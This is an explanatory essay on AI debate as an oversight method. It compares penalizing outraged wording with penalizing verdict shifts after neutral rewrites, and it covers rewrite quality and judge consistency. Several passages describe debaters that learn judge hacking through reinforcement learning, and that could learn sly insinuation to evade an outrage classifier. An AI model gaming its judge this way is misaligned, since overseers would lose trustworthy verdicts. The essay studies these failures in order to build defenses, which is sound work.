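# Testing AI debate verdicts by rewriting arguments in a neutral style

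## Outrage in AI debate and two ways to penalize it

In AI debate, two AI models argue opposite answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another language model, picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. Someone who could not work out an answer alone may still be able to tell which of two experts has the better argument, especially if each expert gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Debate works less well if a debater can win through tone. On a question of value, such as whether a country should let people sell a kidney, a debater might win by sounding outraged. A designer can discourage this by deducting reward for outraged words. Alternatively, the designer can have the argument rewritten in a neutral tone, ask for a second verdict, and deduct reward if the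 verdict changes.

For example, in the debates in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), one model, Claude Opus 4.5, argued both sides. Each debater wrote three turns of at most 100 words. In every round, the two debaters wrote at the same time and could see only the earlier rounds. The judge chose between two statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100, once before reading the debate and once after.

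An experiment like that uses the verdict as a measurement, but training uses it as the reward. The winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and reinforcement learning adjusts the debater to produce more of the kind of text that won. Carro and colleagues list some early results. Kenton and colleagues reported in 2026 that debate training reduced reward hacking, where a model collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the same year, Wells and colleagues trained debaters with a weaker model as judge. Accuracy on mathematical problems rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses, which is called judge hacking.

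Outrage is a plausible route to judge hacking because the reward is the same for every win. If angry speeches win slightly more often than calm ones, training will push debaters toward anger whether or not it bears on the merits. Something similar happens to people. In *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) analyzed the posts of 7,331 Twitter users. When a user's outraged posts drew double the usual likes and shares, their model predicted 2 to 3% more outrage from that user the next day. The effect is small and observational, but the researchers also ran two experiments on a mock Twitter, where participants chose outraged posts more often when likes rewarded that choice.

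### Why questions of value are harder

Debate seems to help human judges on questions of fact. Carro and colleagues wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. About half of their human judges started with a mistaken belief about the subject. Reading a debate raised human accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single AI adviser that argued for one answer did not raise it. Results were mixed for weaker model judges. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 79.0%, just short of statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models probably knew many of the answers already, so debate could add little.

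An earlier experiment with human judges had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited people with mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about the disease. Their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate.

All of these percentages depend on an answer key. Carro and colleagues knew which statement in each pair was true, and Rahman and colleagues used claims that experts had checked against journal articles. There is no answer key for whether people should be free to sell a kidney. Suppose a judge leans toward allowing it, reads a furious speech about the exploitation of the poor, and switches sides. The judge may have recognized a wrong they had not considered before, or the speech's anger may have swayed them. The researcher can't look up whether the switch was an improvement, as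 they could on a factual question, so any check on the debater has to work without knowing which side deserved to win.

### Scoring the words

Outrage wording is language that expresses moral anger or disgust at a person, an act or a proposal. Under the fuller definition that Brady and colleagues gave their annotators, a person expresses moral outrage if they have feelings about what they see as a violation of their morals, those feelings consist of emotions such as anger, disgust and contempt, and the feelings come with blame, with holding someone responsible or with a wish to punish. The definition concerns expression. Brady and colleagues could not measure what their Twitter users felt, and the definition can be applied to an AI debater without asking whether it feels anything. For example, "Only a monster would strip the poor for parts" is outrage wording, but "Most sellers would be people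 in debt" is not, even though it may leave a reader just as angry.

A word penalty is a deduction for outrage wording, whatever its effect on the judge. A program reads the debater's text and returns a score *o*, say from 0 (no outrage wording) to 1 (a great deal), and the reward becomes

reward = win − λ·*o*

where *win* is 1 or 0 and λ is a number that the designer picks to set the cost of outrage. With λ at 0.3, a debater that wins with a furious speech scoring 0.9 earns 0.73. If it wins with a calm speech scoring 0.1, it earns 0.97.

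Under this rule, a debater that maximizes expected reward will still choose the furious speech whenever it raises the chance of winning by more than λ times the difference in scores, which here is 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. So it gives up outrage that would have added 10 percentage points to its chance of winning and keeps outrage that adds 30, which is backwards if the worry is about outrage that sways judges. Raising λ above 1.25 fixes this, because the added penalty for the furious speech then outweighs any possible gain in the chance of winning. But a debater then does better to lose calmly than to win furiously, and any mistake in *o* has a very large effect on the reward.

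The oldest method of measuring *o* is a word list. Strathern, Schoenfeld and colleagues (2020) applied LIWC, a standard list from psychology, to 21 storms of outrage on Twitter in *Against the Others! Detecting Moral Outrage in Social Media Networks*. Changes in word use helped them detect when a storm broke out. But when they compared the list's output with the tweets by hand, they found many cynical statements that it had missed.

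Brady and colleagues built a trained alternative, the Digital Outrage Classifier, for their Twitter study. It is a neural network of a type older than today's language models, trained on 26,000 tweets about five American controversies. The confirmation of Brett Kavanaugh to the Supreme Court accounted for 16,000 of the tweets, and five liberals and five conservatives rated each of those. The other four controversies supplied 2,500 tweets each, and one of them, the forced removal of a passenger from a United Airlines plane, was not partisan. The classifier matched the human labels 75% of the time. Its output correlated only weakly with that of a general negative-sentiment detector, so it was detecting something narrower than negativity. Brady and colleagues warn that it may not generalize to other platforms or topics.

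Newer detectors use different methods. Chuai, Lenzini and colleagues (2025), in *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts*, multiplied the probabilities of anger and disgust from a general emotion classifier. Their conclusions were the same when they used the Digital Outrage Classifier instead. In September 2026 Qi, Ito and colleagues, in *From Detection to Characterization*, published a detector for ragebait, meaning posts that aim to provoke anger, on Japanese X. GPT-5.4 mini labeled the training posts, and three small language models trained on those labels voted on each test post. The vote matched GPT-5.4 mini's labels on 84% of a test set split evenly between ragebait and other posts. Two people who labeled a sample agreed with each other 78.5% of the time and with GPT-5.4 mini about 75% of the time. Such disagreement between people about what counts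 as ragebait limits how certain a detector can be.

All of this evidence comes from social media. None of these teams tested their detectors on speeches from AI debates, so the detectors' error rates there are unknown.

### Where the words mislead

The most basic objection to a word penalty is that outrage is sometimes the right response. Chuai and colleagues studied 2.2 million replies to 1,841 misleading posts on X, before and after the platform attached a correction written by other users. Moral outrage in the replies rose by 16% after the correction appeared, probably because people learned that the author had misled them and objected to it. A word penalty would have penalized these later replies more, even though their writers were better informed.

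A cruder version of the same problem is that texts often use moral words only because of their subject matter. Becker, Sommer and colleagues (2025), in *The Moralization Corpus*, used a dictionary of about 3,000 words that tend to signal morality to search German newspapers, parliamentary debates, books and other texts for passages that invoke a moral value to back a demand, a wider category than outrage. In most of their data, only 18% of the passages found this way did so. The rest merely contained the words, as a neutral description of research on child poverty would. The 18% is probably too low, because experts later rechecked one portion of the data and found a share of 45% there, though that still means more than half of the passages were false alarms.

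Language models did better than a dictionary could, but they still flagged too many passages as moralizing. They flagged 59% of 150 passages, while the expert annotators flagged 38%. Becker and colleagues traced many of the errors to words such as "duty" and "responsibility" in descriptions and quotations. In a debate about kidney sales, both sides need words like "exploit", "coerce" and "harm" to state their case. A debater trained with a score that penalized these words regardless of how they were used would learn to avoid them, and the judge would get a vaguer argument.

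Emotion classifiers also make more errors on some dialects than on others. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (Dorn, Chance and colleagues, 2025) tested them on tweets from Los Angeles, some of which had many features of African American Vernacular English. For those tweets, the standard was the judgment of African American annotators fluent in the dialect. SpanEmo, a popular classifier, falsely reported anger in 25% of the tweets with few or no dialect features and in 60% of the tweets with many. Some of these errors come from the study's low threshold for counting an emotion as present. GPT-4o-mini falsely reported anger far less often overall, but its rate was still 2.8 times as high on the dialect, and its rate for disgust was 2.9 times as high. An outrage score that multiplied anger by disgust would compound the errors. Profanity seems to be part of the cause, because the labels from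 the classifiers and from annotators outside the community followed swearing more closely than the labels from the dialect's own speakers did.

AI debaters mostly write standard English, so a classifier's trouble with dialect affects them mainly when they quote other people. A debater that quotes testimony from people whom a policy would affect would run a higher risk of a deduction if those people speak a dialect that the classifier handles badly. Training would then teach the debater to paraphrase such testimony or leave it out. Nobody appears to have measured this in debates.

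The score can also make the opposite error and miss outrage. Qi and colleagues point out that ragebait can work through irony, exaggeration or selective framing, without expressing anger. One of their examples claims that people who call themselves neither right-wing nor left-wing are almost always right-wing, and adds "I wonder why." It contains no angry words, but GPT and both human annotators recognized it as ragebait. Becker and colleagues similarly found that when models missed a moral appeal, it was usually because the demand was implicit, and that irony sometimes misled them.

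These misses are a nuisance in a fixed collection of posts, but they are worse under training, because the debater's reward then depends on finding text that sways the judge and keeps *o* low. If the judge is susceptible to provocation, a sly remark does both, so a word penalty gives the debater a reason to learn sly remarks instead of open insults. The transcript will then look more civil, but the judge will be no better protected. This argument is based on how the incentive works, and measuring the strength of the effect would take a training run.

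### What a word penalty has going for it

However, a word penalty is cheap to run. Qi and colleagues ran their three small models over 17.4 million posts. Dorn and colleagues ran small classifiers on 2.7 million tweets but could afford to run GPT-4o-mini on only 2,500. A small model can also do better than a large one. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) compared BERT, a small model trained for the task, with prompted large models, and BERT was better at identifying which moral values a text expressed. The large models missed between 58% and 90% of the cases involving loyalty or sanctity. They included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and are old by now, so the gap may have closed, but small models are still cheaper.

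A classifier-based penalty is also predictable in three ways that a judge's verdict is not: a fixed classifier returns the same score for the same text every time, a developer can compute the score before any debate takes place, and an auditor can look for the words that raised it.

A word penalty also needs no second verdict, which saves a lot of time when the judges are human. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 debate sessions of about 11 minutes each, or roughly 82 hours of judging. Judging every debate again in a neutral version would take about as long if the second reading went at the same pace.

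Someone might also want debaters to be civil even when outrage changes nobody's mind. A word penalty is the natural tool for that, and most of the objections above then become objections to the classifier's accuracy. The objections are stronger when the purpose is to stop debaters from winning by presentation, because *o* contains no information about why the judge decided as they did.

### Penalizing the effect

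The alternative is to measure how much the outrage affected the verdict. After the judge has given a verdict, a language model produces a neutral rewrite, which keeps the argument's claims, evidence and reasoning but removes its emotional tone. A judge then decides the debate again using the rewrite in place of the original. The verdict shift is the change in the probability that the judge picks the debater, and a sensitivity penalty is a deduction from the debater's reward that depends on the size of that shift. A debater that would have won anyway keeps its full reward, however angry it sounded, but one that no longer wins after the rewrite loses some of it. No published study seems to have run this whole procedure on AI debates about values, so most of the evidence for and against it comes from related tasks.

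The two penalties can agree or disagree, depending on whether the wording is outraged and whether the presentation affects the verdict.

| | Verdict holds after the neutral rewrite | Verdict moves after the neutral rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| **Outraged wording** | Only the word penalty deducts | Both deduct |
| **Calm wording** | Neither deducts | Only the sensitivity penalty deducts |

Suppose a debater argues against kidney sales in a speech full of disgust, and the judge picks that debater with probability 0.80. If the probability is 0.79 after a neutral rewrite, the speech persuaded the judge almost entirely through its reasons. The word penalty still applies in full, while the sensitivity penalty is close to zero. If the probability is 0.55 after the rewrite, both penalties apply, but the word penalty is the same size as before because the words in the original speech are the same.

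Now suppose the debater has learned to avoid outraged language and writes, in an even tone, that one does wonder which families will be doing the selling. The outrage score is near zero, so the word penalty is too. The sensitivity penalty still applies if the rewriting model turns the insinuation into the plain claim that most sellers would be poor and the probability falls from 0.70 to 0.50. However, this penalty depends on the rewrite removing what swayed the judge. A calm speech that wins through its choice of facts could keep its framing after a neutral rewrite, and then neither penalty would apply.

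The case where both penalties apply is more problematic than the table suggests, because some outrage is both warranted and effective. A judge can learn from a speaker's disgust that a wrong is grave. If the judge gives that proper weight, removing the disgust will shift the verdict, and the sensitivity penalty will fall on a debater who did nothing wrong. A defender of the penalty can reply that gravity is a claim like any other, and that a good neutral rewrite would keep it by saying explicitly that the practice seriously harms people who cannot easily refuse. Whether the penalty is fair to such a debater therefore depends a good deal on the quality of the rewrite.

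## Writing the neutral version of an argument

If a neutral rewrite removes a reason along with the angry tone, and the judge then switches sides, nobody can tell which removal changed the verdict.

Suppose a city is deciding whether to close a rural ambulance station and spend the money on a screening program that would save more lives. Debater A opposes the closure:

> This plan is a disgrace. Closing the station would add 12 minutes to the average ambulance journey, and the city's own report expects two more deaths a year. Two people, left to die on a kitchen floor so that some smug official can balance a budget! These families pay the same taxes as everyone else, and the city promised them an ambulance when it absorbed their villages. It is wrong to trade these lives for savings, and it is sickening that anyone would suggest it.

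Debater B supports it calmly:

> The station costs as much as a screening program that would prevent six deaths a year. The same report expects closing the station to cause two. Those two deaths matter, but so do the six that the city would allow by not funding the screening. The money should go where it saves the most people.

### Listing the content first

Before the rewriting model changes a word of A's passage, it should list what the passage asserts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, worked from a similar list when they generated AI debates about detective stories. A content plan set out what each turn should argue and which evidence it should use, and a separate style plan governed the wording. For most of their manipulated debates they kept the content plan and changed only the style plan. A rewriter has to work in the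 other direction and recover the plan from a finished speech. For A's passage, it might look like this:

| Claim | Support in the passage | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Closure would add 12 minutes to the average journey | None | Stated as fact |
| Two more people a year would die, at home and without help | The city's report, for the number | Expected |
| The aim is to balance a budget | None | Stated as fact |
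| The city owes these families an ambulance | Equal taxes and a promise | Implied |
| It is wrong to trade these lives for savings, and seriously wrong to propose it | The deaths and the promise | Stated flatly |
| The city should reject the plan | Everything above | Implied |

The confidence column is there because a rewrite can easily make a claim sound more or less certain. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 neutralize biased Wikipedia edits. One edit said that an herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. One of GPT-4's versions said the clinic "claims to treat" them, which is more doubtful, while a Wikipedia editor had written "treats", which is more certain. In A's passage, "expects two more deaths" should not become "will cause" or "might cause".

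Weak claims belong on the list too. For example, A says the closure is about balancing a budget, although the money would go to screening. That is misleading, but it is B's job to point it out. A rewriter that corrected the claim would be taking part in the debate.

With the list in hand, the model can write a neutral version:

> The city should not adopt this plan. Closing the station would add 12 minutes to the average ambulance journey, and the city's own report expects two more deaths a year. Those two people would die at home, waiting for help, so that an official can balance a budget. These families pay the same taxes as everyone else, and the city promised them an ambulance when it absorbed their villages. It is wrong to trade these lives for savings, and seriously wrong to propose it.

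The neutral version drops the insult to the official and replaces the mention of the kitchen floor with a death at home. "Sickening" was harder to rewrite because it expresses a feeling and also implies that proposing the plan is more than a minor mistake. The neutral version keeps only that implication, as "seriously wrong". Another rewriter might have picked a stronger or weaker phrase, since no rule settles how serious a wrong the original word implied. Even carefully chosen neutral wording frames the matter to some degree.

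Here is a bad rewrite:

> The city should consider this plan carefully. Closing the station would add 12 minutes to the average ambulance journey, and the city's own report expects two more deaths a year. These families pay the same taxes as everyone else, and the city promised them an ambulance when it absorbed their villages. The city should weigh these concerns against the savings.

This version sounds even more neutral, but it replaces A's moral claim with advice to think carefully, so A no longer opposes anything. If the judge now sides with B, A would receive a sensitivity penalty for outrage, even though the missing claim may explain the whole change in the verdict.

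### Lessons from Wikipedia

Much of the early research on automatic neutralizing used data from Wikipedia. In *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 sentence pairs, each showing a sentence before and after an editor removed bias. They trained their systems on the pairs where the editor had changed a single word, and the best system reproduced the editor's version exactly for 45.8% of test sentences.

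Some of the outputs show why this is a poor model for debates. One system changed a man's "exploitation" of leased labor to his "actions", where the human editor had written "use". A debater who says "exploitation" is making a moral claim, and both edits deleted that claim. When a user told the system to replace "massacre", it wrote "incident".

The editor was following a different idea of neutrality. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) explains that under Wikipedia's policy, an article should represent all significant published views fairly and in proportion. A neutral rewrite of A's speech should instead represent one view in full. *WETBench* (2025), a benchmark for detecting machine-written text on Wikipedia, includes a neutralizing prompt that lists the policy's principles, such as not stating opinions as facts and preferring nonjudgmental language. A model that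 followed those principles here would probably write that critics consider the closure wrong, and A would then be reporting the dispute instead of arguing a side. The prompt also includes an instruction to make as few changes as possible, which does suit a debate.

Models don't follow it very well, though. Ashkinaze and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 200 biased edits under four sets of instructions and compared the 800 rewrites with what Wikipedia's editors had done. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words that GPT-4 did. It changed an average of 13.9 words per edit, compared with the editors' 3.8. The editors mostly deleted words, while GPT-4 added more than it removed. Telling it to change only what was necessary helped somewhat. With the simpler of two prompting methods, the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors'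 rose from 37% to 47%, but the share of the editors' removals that it caught fell from 77% to 67%.

### When better tone means less content

Arguments are closer to debate speeches than encyclopedia sentences are. Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, trained a model to rewrite forum posts and other online arguments that were too emotional, unserious or unclear. The heart of the reward was

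reward = α·similarity + (1 − α)·appropriateness

where similarity measures how close the rewrite is to the original, appropriateness is a classifier's score, and α sets the balance between them. Human raters scored the results from 1 to 5. The version trained for appropriateness alone got 3.77 for appropriateness and 2.65 for preserving the meaning. A version that gave similarity more weight got 2.70 and 4.75.

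When raters compared whole rewrites, they preferred the less faithful ones. They ranked the version trained only for appropriateness first of six for 45% of the arguments, and the most faithful version last for 52%. In rare cases, raters noticed that a rewrite had reversed the original position, for instance by changing "not" to "is", or had neutralized it by adding counterarguments, much as the bad rewrite of A's speech does. This happened especially often with short arguments, which is a concern for debates with 100-word turns.

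Two years later, a follow-up by Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth (2026), *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning*, tried to keep the changes small by training a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, to suggest separate edits that a person could accept or reject one at a time. They then ran the model repeatedly on its own output, for 11 rounds in total. Between the first round and the last, the share of arguments that a classifier accepted as appropriate rose by 24 percentage points, while similarity to the original fell by 0.243 on a scale where 1 is an exact copy. Individual edits stayed nearly as close to the text they changed as in the first round, but these small and mostly acceptable edits added up to a different argument. Human raters nevertheless ranked the round-11 version first of four in 82% of comparisons. Larger models showed the same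 trade-off. GPT-5, prompted without special training, made more arguments appropriate than one round of the trained model did (62% against 42%), but its rewrites were less similar to the originals (0.63 against 0.74).

A model asked only to fix grammar can still change an argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise 86 student essays on self-driving cars. One student had written that the perks do not outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready". Claude Haiku, asked to correct only grammar, wrote that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits, but still concluded that America is not ready. The edit reversed the premise, so it no longer supported the conclusion, and dropped "perhaps". Across the essays, the models' edits also roughly doubled the positive and negative emotional language,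 so a model asked to remove emotion from an argument could add it instead.

None of these experiments used AI debates. Today's best models are stronger than the ones tested and probably make fewer such mistakes, but nobody seems to have measured how many they make on speeches like A's.

### Taking something out is harder than putting it in

Neutralizing an argument mainly means removing features from it, and models seem to be worse at removing a feature than at adding one. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote answers to find out what reward models, which score another model's answers during training, respond to. For 50 pairs of answers, they had GPT-5-mini add a feature to the lower-scoring answer or remove it from the higher-scoring one, without changing anything else. A typical feature was answering the question before giving context. In one procedure, GPT-5-mini received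 only the instruction. In the other, a model first marked the exact phrases that carried the feature. Two models then scored the quality of the rewrites from 1 to 10.

| Scored by | Adding, instruction only | Removing, instruction only | Adding, phrases marked | Removing, phrases marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 9.38 | 7.97 | 9.60 | 9.32 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 9.44 | 8.43 | 9.49 | 9.19 |

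Marking the phrases nearly closed the gap. The second procedure also discarded features that did not clearly distinguish the two answers, so the marking may not explain all of the improvement. GPT-5-mini scored its own rewrites, but GPT-4.1-mini's scores have the same pattern. No person scored the rewrites, and the features were simpler than outrage, which runs through a whole speech.

Still, the method is easy to copy. For A's passage, a model would first mark "a disgrace", "left to die on a kitchen floor", "some smug official" and "it is sickening that anyone would suggest it". The rewriter would then have no reason to change the sentence about taxes and the promise.

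### Why a similarity score is not enough

The easiest check is to compute how similar the rewrite is to the original. BLEU and ROUGE, two standard scores, count the words and short phrases that two texts share. *AutoJourn* (2026), a system for automated journalism, still uses them to check whether its neutralized sentences keep their content.

A simple version of this check, which measures the share of a rewrite's words that also appear in the original, fails on the ambulance example. The good rewrite shares 74 of its 84 words with A's original and the bad one shares 53 of its 60, so both score 88%. If missing words also counted, the bad rewrite would score lower because it is shorter, but it would score about the same if the rewriter had kept the moral claim and dropped nine words about taxes instead. Adding "not" before "wrong" would reverse A's position and barely change the score. Pryzant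 and colleagues had people rate how much the meaning of each sentence had changed, and the word-overlap score BLEU had a correlation of only 0.16 with those ratings.

Newer scores compare numerical representations of meaning, so a synonym can count as a match. But they still reduce a whole passage to one number, and losing one sentence may not lower that number much if the rest is intact.

Another common check is whether the rewrite contradicts the original. *Multi-Agent Large Language Model Based Emotional Detoxification Through Personalized Intensity Control* (2026) describes a system that tones down emotional text while keeping its facts, names and numbers. To evaluate the system, a second model assumes the original is true and judges whether the rewrite follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and the paper reports the share of contradictions. This check would catch a reversed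 claim but miss a deleted one, because leaving out a claim doesn't contradict the original.

The writer has to check the rewrite against the list to confirm that each item is still there. For example, the bad version omits the claim that it is wrong to trade these lives for savings, which the good version keeps.

### Checking and repairing the rewrite

The rewriting model could do this check itself. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, used a self-check of this kind in a study of whether model judges favor answers in certain languages. For one part of it, they needed each correct and incorrect answer in the style of the model under test, and GPT-4.1 did the rewriting. After a first draft, it had to answer five questions:

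- Had it marked the core of each answer?
- Were the correct and incorrect versions identical outside that core?
- Did the surrounding text give the answer away?
- Had it kept details such as capital letters and bold type?
- Had it invented any style that the model had not used?

The questions are sensible, but an example in the paper suggests that a self-check can miss problems. The debate question in that example was about what makes an action "intrinsically permissible", and the model's own reply had ended with "regardless of its consequences". GPT-4.1 left that phrase in both versions. The incorrect version therefore describes an action as permissible only because of its effects and also regardless of its consequences, a contradiction that gives the answer away. Zhou and colleagues say they had too many rewrites to verify by hand.

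A second model is a safer choice. It can read the rewrite without seeing the original and list the claims, evidence, reasoning and confidence it finds. Comparing this list with the first shows what the rewrite lost and what it invented. Moral claims need particular attention. *News is More than a Collection of Facts* (2025) found that readers thought news summaries preserved an article's moral framing better when the summarizing model first picked out the morally loaded words and kept them. A neutral rewrite should keep the moral claim but can drop the loaded words, since they may include heated ones like "disgrace". Finally, an outrage classifier or another model can confirm that the tone has changed.

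People should also check a sample of the rewrites. Chen and Eger used a language model to vary the emotional tone of arguments and reported a rating of 4.5 out of 5 for preserved content. Ziegenbein and colleagues' raters preferred unfaithful rewrites when asked about overall quality, so raters should instead answer whether each listed item is still in the rewrite.

If a rewrite fails, the checker returns it to the rewriter and names the missing item. It would help if the rewriter made separate edits, as Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth trained their model to do, because the checker could then reject one edit and keep the others. After a few failed attempts, it is better to leave the speech out of the test than to penalize a debater because of a bad rewrite. Some speeches may contain only an insult, and those have no neutral version.

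Accepting a rewrite must never depend on the verdict. Liu and colleagues tested each manipulated debate on six language models and regenerated it unless at least one model moved toward the manipulated side and none moved away. That rule suited an experiment that needed strong manipulations, but in a penalty it would create artificial verdict shifts. Errors will remain even after careful checking, so any measure of the verdict shift has to correct for them.

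### Who rewrites, and what happens to quotations

The rewriter should be independent of both debaters. If A wrote its own neutral version, it would have an incentive to make that version as persuasive as possible, so that the verdict would hold and the penalty would be small, while B would have an incentive to make it weak. The rewriter also should not be told which side won the first verdict, or it might produce the result the researcher seems to expect. In the debates by Carro and colleagues, where Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, a model from another company would be a natural choice. Preferably, the rewriter should not be the judge either, because model judges tend to favor text they wrote.

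B's speech needs the same treatment, even though it is already calm, because a rewriting model changes more than tone. In the Wikipedia experiment, people found GPT-4's versions more fluent than the editors' versions in 57% to 65% of comparisons, depending on the prompting method. If only A's speech went through the rewriter, A might gain from the polish or lose from the rewriter's errors, and either effect could be mistaken for an effect of outrage. Ziegenbein, Stahl and Wachsmuth warn that automatic editing can suppress passionate or culturally specific ways of speaking, so even with identical instructions, a rewriter may damage one side's speech more than the other's.

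Rebuttals are harder to neutralize because debaters quote each other. If A calls a plan a disgrace, B might reply, "My opponent calls this plan a disgrace, but never explains why two deaths outweigh six." Once the rewriter has neutralized A's speech, B is quoting a word that the judge can't find, and the quotation puts the emotive language back into the debate. The rewriter can avoid this by working through the transcript in order, recording every replaced phrase, and using the same replacement wherever the phrase is quoted. B's reply then becomes, "My opponent calls this plan seriously wrong, but never explains why two deaths outweigh six." This doesn't work if B's whole point is that A insults people instead of arguing, because the insults are no longer in A's speech. The rewriter can remove B's remark and record the removal, and the researcher can leave such debates out of the analysis.

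Quotations from outside the debate are different because they are evidence. Models can mistake a quoted word for the writer's own. In another part of their study, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models flagged a sentence as biased for containing "hypocrite", although it only reported what an advertisement had called Barack Obama. The experts who assessed the summaries in *News is More than a Collection of Facts* stressed that quoted text should stay unchanged. But if the rewriter never changes quotations, A can quote a furious widow instead of writing angrily, and the anger will survive the rewrite. Paraphrasing the widow would remove the anger, but the judge would no longer see her testimony in her own words. The designer has to choose one rule and apply it to both sides.

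## Measuring whether the verdict changed

Suppose the judge picks A after reading the original ambulance debate, then picks B after reading the neutral version. This single change is weak evidence that A won through outrage. A model judge can also switch sides when it reads exactly the same text twice, and a rewriting model changes length, grammar and fluency as well as tone.

### How often judges disagree with themselves

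Repeat disagreement is the share of cases in which a judge's choice changes when it judges the same text again. Yagubyan (2026) measured something similar in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two good answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a question differed from its most common verdict on that question.

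Yagubyan's flip rate is the share of verdicts that differ from the judge's usual verdict on a question, but any two verdicts on that question disagree more often than that. A judge that picks A 70% of the time departs from its usual verdict 30% of the time, while two of its verdicts disagree 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%, of the time. Yagubyan's flip rate of 13.6% therefore implies that two verdicts on the same question would disagree between 14% and 24% of the time, depending on how unevenly the instability is spread over the questions.

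Repeat disagreement varied widely between questions. On 14 of the questions, 2.9% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict, while on the other 15 the average was 23.6%. It also varied between judges. On the two ethics questions, GPT-4o-mini never changed its verdict, but 27% of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts differed from its majority verdict. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so verdicts should be steadier in a lopsided debate. Some of the disagreement may also come from the order of the two answers, which varied at random between trials. Still, a researcher needs to measure repeat disagreement separately for each debate, using the judge that will decide it, rather than apply one figure everywhere.

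Setting the judge's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero makes its verdicts more consistent but can hide how close a decision was. It cut the share of off-majority verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. But a judge that is almost evenly split between two verdicts will now give the same one nearly every time, and a trivial change of wording may be enough to change its verdict. That change would look meaningful because repeated runs almost always agreed.

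### Shifts and flips

The verdict shift is the change in a debater's chance of winning, and it can be positive or negative. If A wins 70% of the time with the original speech and 52% with the neutral rewrite, A's verdict shift is −18 percentage points. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the judge's choice changes between two versions, in either direction.

The average verdict shift can be zero even when many verdicts flip. Suppose a judge decides 100 debates in both versions, and the neutral rewrite turns 12 of A's wins into losses and 12 of A's losses into wins, perhaps because anger helps in some debates and backfires in others. These changes cancel out in the average, but the flip rate is 24%. Whether 24% is a lot depends on repeat disagreement, which is how often the judge changes its verdict when it rereads the original debate. If that rate is 20%, most of the flips are probably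 noise.

An overall rate can hide changes in individual verdicts. In one test in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model judges decided legal disputes twice, with the order of the parties and their arguments reversed the second time. A DeepSeek model reached a different result in 16.4% of trials. But it picked the first party 53% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from half, so someone who looked only at that rate would have concluded that order made no difference to this judge.

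### The versions to compare

To separate the effect of tone from the other effects of rewriting, the researcher needs a tone-keeping paraphrase, a control that changes the words but keeps the emotional tone. For example, "This plan is a disgrace" in A's speech might become "This plan is shameful". The same model produces both the paraphrase and the neutral version, so they should have much the same polish.

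Polish alone can greatly affect a text's score. In *Judging a Review by its Cover*, Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2026) studied 29 metrics that use a language model to score peer reviews of machine-learning papers and are meant to measure substance, such as depth of analysis. They compared the scores of 674 human reviews with those of 4,044 machine rewrites that kept each review's judgments and arguments. Scores differed significantly on 23 of the 29 metrics. The rewrites' scores mostly rose on three of the four sets of metrics and fell on the fourth, so a researcher can't assume that polish always helps.

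A full design for one debate has eight conditions:

| Condition | A's speech | B's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| A paraphrased | Tone-keeping paraphrase | Original |
| A neutral | Neutral rewrite | Original |
| B paraphrased | Original | Tone-keeping paraphrase |
| B neutral | Original | Neutral rewrite |
| Both paraphrased | Tone-keeping paraphrase | Tone-keeping paraphrase |
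| Both neutral | Neutral rewrite | Neutral rewrite |
| Evidence changed | Original, with a different fact | Original, with the same different fact |

The effect of A's tone is the difference between the "A paraphrased" and "A neutral" conditions. B's speech is the same in both, except that any quotations of A match A's wording in that condition.

Rewriting each debater's speech alone matters because the effects of outrage can cancel out when both debaters use it. If outrage gives each of them 10 points, neutralizing both speeches may leave the verdict unchanged, even though each debater relied on tone. But rewriting only one speech sets a calm speaker against a heated one, and the judge may react to the contrast. The conditions in which both speeches are rewritten show how debater A does without that contrast.

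The judge should see every condition with A speaking first and with B speaking first, because the order can affect the verdict. Carro and colleagues showed each debate in both orders for this reason. Their debaters wrote simultaneously because an earlier experiment had found that judges could favor whoever spoke second. The wording of the judge's instructions should stay fixed, since it can change verdicts too. When Yagubyan replaced the prompt with a paraphrase, the judge's majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

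### Checking that the judge still responds to substance

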